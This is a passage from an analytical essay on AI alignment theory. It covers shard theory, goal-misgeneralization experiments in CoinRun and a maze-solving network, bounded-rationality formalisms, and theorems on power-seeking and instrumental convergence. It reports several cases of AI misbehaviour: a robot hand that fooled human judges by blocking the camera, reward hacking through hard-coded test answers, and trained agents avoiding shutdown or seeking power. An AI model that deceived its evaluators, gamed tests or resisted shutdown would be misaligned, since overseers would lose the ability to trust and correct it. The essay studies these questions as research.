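Turner also accepts some limits to the claim. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a reinforcement learner, maximizes reward by definition, though he doubts that any real system approaches it. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show which ones. In 2025 Turner gave up his argument that training couldn't strengthen thoughts about reward early on because the network wouldn't have any yet. A language model has read a great deal about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so the process he describes could strengthen thoughts about reward as easily as thoughts about trash.

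### Pope's case against Yudkowsky

Pope uses the same kind of reasoning against the pessimists. On AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he says that engineers trained GPT-4 to minimize its prediction error, but that any goals it might have don't include minimizing that error unless someone prompts it very strangely. The optimists' explanation of why people like ice cream follows the same pattern.

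Pope doubts, "not very strongly, but somewhat", that anyone could build an intelligence around an arbitrary goal. Yudkowsky has long held that they could. He also holds that human values are fragile. An AI that had all of them except our dislike of boredom might create a future with nothing worth having. Pope agrees that the worrying parts of our values are the ones we don't know about. His solution is to give AI its values by the process that gave us ours. He compares this to copying a painting. A photograph matches the colours better, but a second painter will also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes, even if nobody thought to ask for it.

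Daniel Filan, the host, replied that a camera gives much finer control over whatever we can measure, and that getting a good camera is easier than learning to paint. Pope answered that AI has no equivalent of the camera, because only deep learning has produced systems that do much at all. He thinks the human brain and a language model both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reward to direct the result.

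Even if that is true, a shared learning process leads to shared values only if the rewards and experiences are similar too. Pope and Turner's own example shows how much depends on the baby's reward circuits. To argue from their mechanism that an AI will be safe, they also need a claim about what developers will reward.

### Networks that went to the wrong place

Experiments by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) bear on Turner's claim about reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they trained networks to play simple video games and then changed the games slightly. In CoinRun, a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it elsewhere, the network still avoided the obstacles skilfully but usually ran past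 the coin to the end.

The reward was correct, but the network learned something else that had always accompanied the reward. The experimenters call this goal misgeneralization. It became much rarer when they placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a network trained on levels with the coin anywhere in the last fifth could find it anywhere in the level.

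Even the network that had only seen coins at the end missed fewer of them than it would have if they had been invisible, so the coin still influenced it a little. The training method also uses a second network, the critic, which estimates how much reward is coming. The critic had learned something different from the first network, and gave its highest estimates when the character was just in front of the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the character went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

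They found similar results in other games:

- A mouse trained to find cheese in the top-right corner of a maze went to the corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- A network trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and chose the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference in simpler mazes, but warns that even an agent moving at random usually bumps into one of the objects before time runs out.
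- A network that earned points for opening chests had trained where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, though it needed only half.

Turner's claim about reward predicts results like these, but these results don't favour the optimists, because the pessimists also expect training to instil the wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues presented their work as a warning about advanced AI and defined the failure in the pessimists' terms, as acting capably in a way that seems to optimize some reward other than the intended one. Someone had to examine a network more closely to show that it contains several influences instead of a single wrong goal.

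### Two pulls in one network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues did this under Turner's supervision in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They used one of the networks Langosco's group had trained, which has 3.5 million weights and takes in the whole maze at once. During training, the cheese had been somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

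The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes containing a square at which the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the top-right corner. Always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time, which removes more than a third of the errors. The mouse was more likely to go for the cheese if the cheese was near the top-right corner or near the mouse. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after the researchers controlled for the length of the walk, although the mouse couldn't move through walls.

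Turner had proposed testing for this last effect before the project began, because shard theory led him to expect that seeing something close by would activate the shard. Straight-line distance would not matter to an agent that only aimed to reach the cheese in few steps. This is a small example of a successful novel prediction, which is what Ngo asked Yudkowsky for. The team also expected a mouse far from the top-right region to be less interested in the cheese, because it had been rewarded in that region during training, but their early analysis found the opposite after controlling for the other distances. They said this result confused them.

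They also looked inside the network, which about halfway through represents the maze as 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of these channels, the high numbers follow the cheese. To check that these channels matter, the researchers replaced their contents with the contents from a different maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place. Setting a single number in one channel to 5.5 often sent the mouse to the corresponding part of the maze, though some places were hard to steer it to. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must track it too.

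In another test, the researchers recorded the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted the difference while the network was running. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and kept heading towards the top right. Adding the difference did nothing. A similar edit for the top-right corner worked when added but not when subtracted, and the two successful edits also worked together. This is roughly what we would expect if the mouse responded to two separate influences, since weakening one left the other intact, along with the mouse's ability to navigate.

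Some of this has a simpler explanation, however. One reader asked why the researchers treated a channel as part of the mouse's motivation when it might only record where the cheese is. If so, changing the channel could redirect the mouse whether or not it maximizes expected utility, just as a burglar convinced that the jewels are in the attic will go there whether or not he does. Mini and colleagues themselves found that subtracting the cheese difference was often equivalent to hiding the cheese.

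The best evidence for several influences is therefore the mouse's behavior, but a maximizer that valued both the cheese and the corner, and disliked walking, would often behave the same way. Straight-line distance wouldn't affect its behavior unless it used that distance to estimate the length of the walk. Another researcher's paper, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network*, identifies channels near the end of the same network that seem to mean "go up" or "go left". They lead the mouse to the cheese when the cheese is in the top-right region, and often to the top right when it isn't. This might reflect two competing goals, or a single route-finding method that fails in unfamiliar mazes.

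The experiment shows that a network can act competently without pursuing a single outcome in every situation. But the network was small, had no memory and was trained only on mazes, so we can't infer from this experiment whether a system that plans for months would behave the same way.

### Whether shard theory is a theory

Ngo criticized shard theory for much the same reason that he had criticized Yudkowsky. He wrote that it is "not a theory, or even a hypothesis", because its literal claim, that networks are just a set of heuristics, is one that many machine-learning researchers already assume. He thought its supporters were so determined to refute the rational maximizer that they ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. For example, he wanted to know how people's ordinary concern for others sometimes develops into a strict utilitarianism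 that overrides their other values.

Turner replied that he had always taken the default view to mean a collection of shallow statistical tricks, whereas shard theory is about how heuristics interlock to produce intelligence. This is a real difference, but he and Pope had developed that part of the theory least. Turner agreed that the gap was substantial and said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Another critic complained that shard theory begins with reflexes and ends with shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. On this objection, the theory doesn't explain how a crude bag of heuristics becomes a rational agent, because the same question arises again for the shards.

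A commenter in a discussion of Turner's theorems about power-seeking asked him for definitions. If nobody defines "motivations", readers can't tell whether shard theory contradicts the pessimists, since a shard might be a small agent with a utility function that is active only in some situations. The commenter wanted claims formal enough for people to catch errors in them, but wasn't asking for hundreds of hours of proofs. For example, when Thornley objected to the coherence argument, he could identify completeness as the unsupported premise because von Neumann and Morgenstern had written it down as an axiom.

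Turner answered that his hypothesis was informal, but that anyone could grade his predictions. He had predicted that the mouse would sometimes pursue the cheese and sometimes go to the top-right corner, and it did. He agreed that the theory as a whole needed more precision, and said he had started the maze project for that reason.

He is right that an informal theory can produce a prediction that anyone can check, but a difficulty arises when the prediction fails. The mouse's unexpected behaviour far from the corner did not count against shard theory, because nobody had derived the expected behaviour from a version of the theory precise enough to be wrong. Ngo had the same complaint about Yudkowsky's theory when it seemed able to explain both taking money and refusing it out of honour.

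### How heuristics become general intelligence

Nate Soares objected to Turner's published plan for training an AI to care about diamonds. If trainers reward a robot only for approaching diamonds, Soares argued, they will get an unintelligent robot that approaches diamonds. To make it intelligent, they must give it problems that require thought, and the rewards for solving those will strengthen other interests, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Even its interest in diamonds may really be an interest in glitter, or in being near diamonds rather than in there being more of them.

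Then the AI will start to reflect on its own values and resolve the conflicts between them, and Soares thinks the outcome depends heavily on how it does this. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand others one after another, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about people who are far away, or less about people who are near. We can't predict which they will choose from which feeling is stronger now. Turner had written that the AI would become able to tell that it has shards. Soares was willing to grant that it has them, but saw no argument that the diamond shard would prevail.

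This objection successfully undercuts Turner's plan. The juice example explains how a reflex can become a short plan, but not how a collection of such plans becomes a mind that reconsiders what it wants. The objection is weaker as a reason to expect disaster. Soares has no tested theory of reflection either, and his story about what training would strengthen is the sort of informal mechanistic account that pessimists tell others to formalize.

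### Shards that become a maximizer

When asked, Turner said that a wide range of minds made of shards would eventually turn into something like expected-utility maximizers. Suppose an agent cares about dogs and diamonds, and keeps daydreaming about dogs when it should be working. With better habits it could have more of both, so given time and the ability to modify itself, it will look for a way of making decisions that keeps its shards from interfering with each other. This is close to Wentworth and Lorell's argument that John and David would sign a contract about pizza.

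Turner considered this a mild concession, because the agent's shards would guide its choice of utility function, and it would reject any function whose consequences it could foresee and disliked. An agent that likes dogs wouldn't adopt a function that would have it fill half the universe with tiny dog-shaped squiggles. The questioner pointed out that an agent guided by shards might not be clever enough to choose well, that a function that suited the AI might not suit us, and that competition might force the AI to choose before it was ready.

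The concession matters because optimists usually claim that networks will remain bundles of heuristics as they become more capable. Turner claimed instead that a bundle could turn into a maximizer whose values are continuous with its earlier ones. If so, the maximizer's safety depends on whether the original shards were good, which we can't learn just by calling them heuristics.

Another reader argued that rewarding an AI can teach it to deceive the people judging it. Experimenters once rewarded a robot hand whenever human judges thought it had picked up an object, and it learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to have picked it up. By Pope and Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever led to it, so a judge's mistakes will produce shards for deceiving judges. The reader thought children avoid the worst of this because they grow up among people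 at least as clever as they are, who catch them lying. Turner replied that learning from reinforcement is the only process known to have produced human values, so an argument that it can't work for AI has to explain why it worked for us. Pope and Turner's supporters add that developers have complete control over an AI's rewards, which no parent has over a child's, but that control helps only as long as developers can tell good behaviour from behaviour that merely looks good.

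### Suggestive names

Turner defends informality on the grounds that formal terms often have suggestive names, and readers draw conclusions from those names that the mathematics doesn't support. "Reward", for example, sounds like something an agent enjoys. He proposed replacing it with "cognition-updater", which makes it less obvious that a robot would want to seize the reward button. The computer scientist Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in 1976 about programmers who named part of a program UNDERSTAND. He suggested renaming it G0034 to see whether anyone still believed that it understood anything.

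Shah's twitching robot shows that Turner has a point. The robot fits the definition of an expected-utility maximizer perfectly, but the word "maximizer" makes people think of something that plans relentlessly and won't let anyone stop it. Proving that an AI is a maximizer doesn't show that it will behave that way, which needs a separate argument.

Turner nearly made this mistake himself. In 2016, researchers defined "reward hacking" to include both tampering with the reward signal and finding an unintended way to score well, such as writing a program that contains the answers to its tests. When language models began doing the second, people told Turner that this refuted his claim about reward. He drafted a post agreeing that he had been partly wrong, then remembered that his claim was only about systems that pursue the reward signal for its own sake.

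The warning also applies to shard theory, in which shards "bid". Mini and colleagues wrote of interacting with their network's "internal motivational API". If we call the eleven cheese channels G0034, the evidence that they affect the mouse's route is just as good, but we no longer seem to have found a desire. So Turner has given a good reason to choose neutral names and check what each definition covers, but not to do without definitions, since an undefined word can be just as suggestive and it is harder to show when it misleads.

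### What would count against it

Shard theory has testable implications, although its supporters haven't listed them. The table gives four. The tests in the middle column are inferences from the theory, except the one for reward, which Turner proposed.

| Implication | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which goal a network pursues depends on whether the situation resembles those where it earned reward | One fixed ranking of outcomes predicts its choices equally well in every situation | Mostly favourable in the maze network, with one unexplained result |
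| Weakening one influence leaves the others working | Removing the pull of the cheese also ruins the mouse's navigation or its tendency to go to the corner | Favourable, though the edit may only hide the cheese |
| Training does not by itself make a system pursue its reward signal | A system reliably chooses more reward over finishing its task, without anyone having trained it to | Open; Turner now thinks it likelier than he did in 2022 |
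| The order of experiences matters, because later habits build on earlier ones | Networks that get the same rewards in different orders end up with the same tendencies | The maze experiments did not vary the order |

Turner has since made the third of these precise. He predicts that nobody will publish a credible example of a system that, after ordinary reinforcement learning, tries to influence the reward signal itself and, more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. He makes a separate prediction about systems that didn't pick up the idea from reading about misbehaving AI. Both predictions are specific enough to be proven wrong. But even if both hold, they won't show that networks are made of shards, because an AI that maximized diamonds would also turn down reward if accepting it meant fewer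 diamonds.

Other recent work has formalized the failures in the maze but not the theory that Turner used to explain them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilds the cheese-in-the-corner maze to test a training method meant to minimize a network's worst shortfall from the best possible score. Its mathematics involves a true reward and a proxy for it, and does not require shards. Nobody seems to have published a definition of a shard that other researchers have adopted, although the optimists could draw on formal theories of agents with limited reasoning ability.

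A definition would help most in forecasting whether networks will stay bundles of heuristics or become maximizers, which is the forecast that matters most to the dispute. Optimists who expect networks to stay bundles of heuristics can cite the juice example, but so can optimists who agree with Turner that networks may become maximizers. The example doesn't show how capable a network must be before its shards begin to merge.

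## Formal results about agents that are not ideal maximizers

Yudkowsky challenges critics to say what they would put in place of expected utility. Their answer need not be informal, because computer scientists, psychologists and neuroscientists have worked for decades on the mathematics of agents that can't calculate everything. Agents can also approximate the ideal to different degrees. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that real actors maximize utility only approximately, and that this is no reason to deny that they are agents.

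A theory could replace expected utility in this dispute if it passed three tests:

1. It covers systems that run on learned heuristics.
2. It predicts what such systems will do in situations unlike their training.
3. It has implications for whether they are dangerous.

A theory that fails one of these may still be true and useful, but neither side could rely on it alone to forecast how much harm advanced AI will do.

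### Theories of agents with limited computing power

An ideal chess player would examine every possible continuation before each move, which no machine can do. In the 1990s the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed judging the program instead of the move. Their standard, bounded optimality, takes the machine as given and picks out the best program it can run:

best program = argmax over l of V(l, M, E, U).

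Here l is any program that machine M can run, E is the environment, U is the designer's scoring rule, and V is the program's expected score.

Suppose a machine sorts mail and has one second per letter for half the letters and four seconds per letter for the rest. A slow program reads 95% of addresses correctly but takes three seconds per letter, so it gets only 47.5% of the letters right. A fast program takes one second and gets 80% right. If these are the only two programs, the fast one is bounded optimal. On a machine three times as fast, the slow program finishes every letter in time and gets 95% right, so it is bounded optimal there.

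So a bundle of heuristics can be the most rational program a given machine can run. But the best bundle for a small machine may be wrong for a large one, so optimists can't use bounded optimality to argue that networks will keep their present heuristics as they grow. Gradient descent also isn't guaranteed to find the best program, only one that does well on the training data.

Psychologists use a similar idea, resource-rational analysis, to explain human biases. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who did much to develop it, look for the heuristic with the highest expected utility after accounting for the time and effort it takes. When asked at what temperature water boils on Mount Everest, people tend to start from 100°C and adjust downwards, but they stop too soon. If each further adjustment takes time and improves the guess by less than the one before, stopping early makes sense. The theory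 implies that people will adjust less when they lose more by taking time, and more when they lose more by being wrong. Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues found both effects in experiments. The theory therefore makes definite predictions, which is what Ngo wanted from Yudkowsky. To apply it to a neural network, we would need to know which computations use little of the network's resources, and have some reason to think that training finds the best trade-off.

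Logical induction, one of the best-known products of MIRI's agent foundations research, concerns beliefs. The laws of probability require logically equivalent statements to have equal probability, but discovering an equivalence may take a lot of computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) explains that a reasoner with limited resources therefore can't be expected to obey those laws. MIRI's researchers replaced them with a kind of stock market. In Levine's description, the reasoner sets a price for each mathematical statement every day while a slow process proves theorems. Its prices are acceptable if no trader with limited computing power and limited risk can make unlimited profits. Suppose nine in ten statements of some easily recognized kind turn out to be true, but the reasoner keeps pricing them at 50 cents on the dollar. A simple trader could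 make unlimited profits by buying them all, so the prices have to rise.

This works like a money-pump argument, but sets a standard that a real reasoner can meet, since the reasoner may lose some money as long as its losses have a limit. But it applies only to beliefs and not to actions. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* adds that the theory sets no upper bound on a bounded reasoner's capabilities and gives no useful estimate of how much computation the reasoner will need.

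*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) applies similar reasoning to choices. Its agent faces an endless series of decisions, and each hypothesis recommends an option and predicts a reward. To be rational, the agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose recommendations yield the high rewards they predict. Such an agent learns to value a lottery at its expected reward, so something like expected utility follows from these requirements without being assumed.

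This may be the closest we have to a mathematical theory of shards, since Pope and Turner also describe shards as making bids. But these hypotheses all promise reward, whereas a juice shard bids for juice, and Turner insists that reward and juice are different. The guarantees also apply to the long run, for an agent that never stops learning, and one bad decision could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

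Active inference, which comes from theoretical neuroscience, looks the least like expected utility. The agent has a goal distribution g, a set of probabilities that describes the observations it would like to receive, and it acts so that its observations will be unsurprising by that standard. Levine gives the score that it tries to make small, the expected free energy of a policy π:

F(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ).

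Here xₜ is the observation at time t and zₜ is the hidden state of the world. The first sum is the expected surprise. The second is the mutual information between state and observation, or how much the agent expects to learn about the world from what it sees.

Suppose the goal distribution g gives 80% to feeling warm and 20% to feeling cold. The surprise of an observation is the negative natural logarithm of its probability under g, which is 0.22 for warmth and 1.61 for cold. If the agent is warm nine times in ten with a coat and half the time without one, its expected surprise is 0.36 with the coat and 0.92 without, so an agent that minimizes expected surprise puts on the coat. If log g is the utility of an observation, the expected utilities are −0.36 and −0.92, so an agent that maximizes expected utility also puts on the coat. Minimizing expected surprise is therefore the same as maximizing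 expected utility, for a utility function that adds up over time and depends only on observations.

The second sum matters only when one policy is more informative than another. It makes the agent value information for its own sake, which is partly why the agent doesn't retreat to a dark, quiet room where nothing surprising can happen.

We can also translate in the other direction, since any bounded utility function on observations equals log g plus a constant, for some g. Active inference therefore has much the same weakness that Shah found in expected utility, because someone who chooses g after watching the agent can explain a great deal of what it did.

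| Theory | Covers learned heuristics | Predicts behaviour outside training | Has implications for danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded optimality | Allows them, but describes the best program, not the one training finds | No, since the best program for one environment may do badly in another | Only if we know what the designer's score leaves out |
| Resource-rational analysis | Yes, in people | Yes, when the costs of time or error change | None directly |
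| Logical induction | No, only beliefs | Only about beliefs, and only in the long run | None directly |
| Bounded inductive rationality | Yes, as competing hypotheses | Only for an agent that keeps learning | None directly |
| Active inference | Partly, since it allows simplified beliefs | Only once someone has specified the goal distribution | Depends entirely on the goal distribution |

None of the five passes all three tests. Yudkowsky could also point out that four of them contain some expected score, which suggests that the concept is hard to avoid. But in bounded optimality and resource-rational analysis, the score belongs to the designer or psychologist grading the program. The hasty mail sorter doesn't want anything, even though it has the best score of any program its machine can run.

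### What a capable agent has to know

Another group of theorems starts from what an agent can do, without assuming that its preferences are consistent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers agents that keep performing well when someone changes how their environment works. Suppose a program chooses between two treatments, and we know that its score depends on cures. Treatment B cures 30% of all patients. Treatment A works only on patients with a certain gene, and we want to find the cure rate for them that the program's choices imply. We vary the proportion of patients who have the gene, tell the program the proportion each time, and watch what it prescribes. If it switches from B to A when the proportion passes 50%, it is acting as though A cures 60% of patients with the gene, because half of 60% is 30%.

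Richens and Everitt apply this method to every cause that affects the score. They prove that, in almost all problems of the type they consider, we can recover an approximate causal model of the environment from the policy of an agent that responds nearly optimally to every such change, and that the model is exact if the responses are optimal.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a companion result about agents that can follow many different instructions. Each instruction is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, we can estimate it from the agent's behaviour with an error of at most

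√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent handles sequences of 201 sub-goals at least half as well as the best possible agent, and a transition happens half the time, the error is at most about 0.07.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between incompatible goals. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. We could tell the agent to make the door open either at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and set up the task so that its first move shows which goal it has chosen. By varying the number, we find where its choice switches, and so roughly how often it expects the lever to work.

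Richens and colleagues tested this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. The method still recovered the environment with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They didn't need von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which they say current agents don't satisfy. That makes the result more useful here than a representation theorem, which can assign beliefs and a utility function even to a policy that acts at random. The result also counts against the view that capable networks are nothing but shallow reflexes. A bundle of heuristics can carry out long and varied projects, but only if the bundle as a whole encodes how its environment works. A second theorem shows that an agent that only has to get immediate results right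 need not encode any of this.

The original proof covers only environments the agent can fully observe, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result. The original proof also shows only that the agent's policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Neither theorem reveals an agent's goals. In the 2024 result the experimenter already knows how the agent is scored, and in the 2025 result gives the agent its goals. As Levine explains, we can't recover both an agent's goal and its model of the world from behaviour alone without further assumptions, because many combinations fit the same behaviour. A drone that sets a pizza down on a motorway may be trying to deliver it using a bad map, or trying to cause an accident using a good one. A pessimist can therefore use these theorems to argue that a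 capable AI will understand the world well enough to be dangerous, but not that it will have dangerous goals. Richens and colleagues hope to use the extracted models for safety, since several proposals for checking an AI's plans require an accurate model of its environment.

### Deriving danger by counting

Turner's work on power-seeking began with ideal agents. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and proves that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that agents don't have to be optimal to have this tendency. Turner now regards most of his work on power-seeking as misdirected.

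In their example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and get either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death is best in two of the six orderings. Whenever it is best, swapping its utility with the apple's or the cherry's makes survival best instead.

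The general theorem covers any decision procedure that depends on an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli call the procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every setting that leads to the first set can be rearranged in n ways that lead to the second, and different rearrangements never produce the same setting. At least n times as many settings then lead to the second set as to the first. For Pac-Man, n is 2.

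This result does not require maximization. Suppose Pac-Man picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 5. He then dies half the time under four of the orderings and never under the other two, so he still dies a third of the time on average. The average is the same if he picks at random from all the outcomes, or if he always picks the one he likes least. Only a procedure that treats the outcomes differently for reasons other than their utilities avoids this result, such as one that goes left whatever the utilities are.

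So the theorem doesn't require the agent to be coherent, and it depends very little on the agent's intelligence. Pac-Man tends to survive because there are two fruits and only one way to die. Intelligence still matters, because it determines which outcomes an agent can reach. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms in which DQN, an early Atari-playing algorithm, never learned to leave the first one. No change to its rewards could make it go anywhere else. An algorithm that explores better can find a sword in another room. If it has been staying in the first room for a key, swapping the value of the key with that of the sword can make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power.

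Whether the settings apply to outcomes or to actions matters for the dispute about heuristics. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. Suppose that every move except down leads to death. An agent that scores final outcomes will go down under most settings, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. But if the agent scores the moves themselves, most settings make it choose one of the other four and die. A network of pure reflexes is more like the agent that scores moves, but according to Pope and Turner, reflexes can grow into simple plans, which would bring the network closer to the agent that scores outcomes.

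A result that holds for most settings also may not hold for the settings that developers choose. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here, since training doesn't pick reward functions at random.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to close this gap by counting only goals that fit the training. They assume that the agent learns some goal, represented as a reward function, and that its behaviour in training was optimal for that goal. In CoinRun, both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level qualify. They then put the agent in a new situation from which it can't return to any state it saw in training, and let it choose between shutting down and carrying on.

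The rewards that the agent's goal assigns to unfamiliar states had no effect on training, so rearranging them gives another goal that fits the training. Suppose the goal makes shutdown the best choice. The agent can visit the shutdown state only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If it is patient enough for repeated visits to count for more than a single visit, shutdown must have a higher reward than each of those states, or the agent would have chosen one of them. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of any such state gives a new goal under which the agent avoids shutdown. With n of these states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training (ignoring ties) lead the agent to avoid shutdown, or 90% if n is 9.

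Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions. One is that no reward is negative. If every state had negative reward, the agent would prefer to be switched off. Another is that training picks at random among the goals consistent with it. The CoinRun experiments are evidence against this, since the network usually favoured the end of the level over the coin, and the experimenters could change that by altering a few training levels. The proof also assumes that rewards in unfamiliar states are unrelated to those in familiar ones. A network that generalizes does relate them, and the two sides disagree about how it does so.

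### When agents would seek power by default

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney drops most of these assumptions about rewards and environments. He still assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, although he doubts the coherence arguments for expecting this. His results therefore don't extend the case for danger to incoherent agents, but they clarify what the claim about power means even for ideal ones.

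Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries over final outcomes that it could bring about. To represent our ignorance of its goals, he draws its utility function from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out none of the possible functions, and ensures that the agent has some preference. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, the agent is more likely than not to choose it. If a position widens the range in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent is certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get it. Survival usually gives an agent more power, because a living agent's options include doing nothing, which leads to roughly the same outcome as dying.

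Real choices usually involve giving up some options to gain others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power predicts what the agent will do in all such choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving each of the others with a probability of ⅓. In the other position, it can raise the probability of any one of them to ½, leaving each of the others with ⅙. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the other three prefers the first position, because it gets a good result for certain rather than with probability ⅚. An agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the second, because it gets that outcome with probability ½ rather than ⅓. Which position is more attractive therefore depends on whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

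The difficulty mostly disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every maximizer would want such power if it had to give up little to get it. Tarsney thinks the result may predict very little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people face rivals and pursuing power requires sacrifices. Pessimists therefore need to show that an AI could have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is a claim about technology and society. Tarsney also says he has not argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random.

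In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and finds only biases towards certain kinds of choice. One is towards choices that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent can have outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and its desire for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The toss is worth the average of two of these numbers, and an average is less often very high than a single number is. The toss is best about 29% of the time, and A and B about 35% each, which is a real but small bias.

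Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving one's present desires, as Bostrom had suggested, and a bias towards choices "which afford more choices later on", as quoted in *The Veto Variable* (2026). But these biases can conflict. An early move that opens up many later choices belongs to more of the possible plans, which favours it, but those plans also leave more to chance, which counts against them. Gallow has written that he has "no idea which of these biases will win out".

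*The Veto Variable* relies partly on convergence and concedes that the size of the effect is an open question. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, goes further and argues that neither the leading informal argument nor the power-seeking theorems establish a version of convergence strong enough to support the case for catastrophe. Even the bias towards preserving desires is open to dispute, since *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals.

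How much a bias matters depends on the conclusion it is meant to support. Tarsney says that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry. But a bias of unknown size is not enough to justify putting the likelihood of extinction above 90%.

### Whether heuristics remove the incentive

Arguments about convergent goals tend to assume an agent with one overriding aim. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function and no separate part of the mind that holds their values. If AI turns out the same way, the incentive to seek power may have no effect on it.

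In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) answer this objection. They grant that an AI more capable than people might run on competing, context-dependent heuristics, but they give two reasons to deny that this would make it insensitive to what is useful.

First, such an AI would almost certainly be able to plan. A network trained by reinforcement learning can develop planning internally even if no one builds a planner into it, and planning is far more flexible than any fixed set of habits. An AI that plans should identify power as useful. The world-model theorem gives some support to the claim about planning, because an agent that can follow long and varied instructions has the information it needs to plan.

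The second reason applies to an AI that can't plan. Training selects heuristics because they are useful, and some useful heuristics are dangerous. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many people would take control of humanity if they could do so securely, and that learned heuristics might partly explain why.

The argument from planning is much stronger than the argument from heuristics, because a planner can work out the value of power in a situation it has never met. Heuristics earn reward in the situations that training contains, and those have not included taking over the world. A habit of collecting keys might or might not grow into a habit of collecting power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite the theorem that seeking power is optimal for most reward functions, but that is another counting argument.

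The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the case for instrumental convergence requires an account of what it means to promote a goal. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung summarize him, the best account compares courses of action, and extreme power generally doesn't promote a goal better than moderate power does. They reply that this depends on the goal. Someone who wants to maximize pleasure, with no limit of time or place, could use a whole galaxy, but someone who wants to have fun tonight has no use for one. They expect commercial pressure to produce AI with open-ended goals. They also expect that disempowering humanity would take a sufficiently superior AI little effort, and that it could seek power while also pursuing its goal more directly.

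They also concede that systems that rely on heuristics, or whose goals are limited, may be less prone to extreme power-seeking than people have assumed, though nobody has confirmed this in complex environments. They present the argument from convergence as credible, but say that establishing it would ultimately take extensive empirical evidence.

### What each side now has to show

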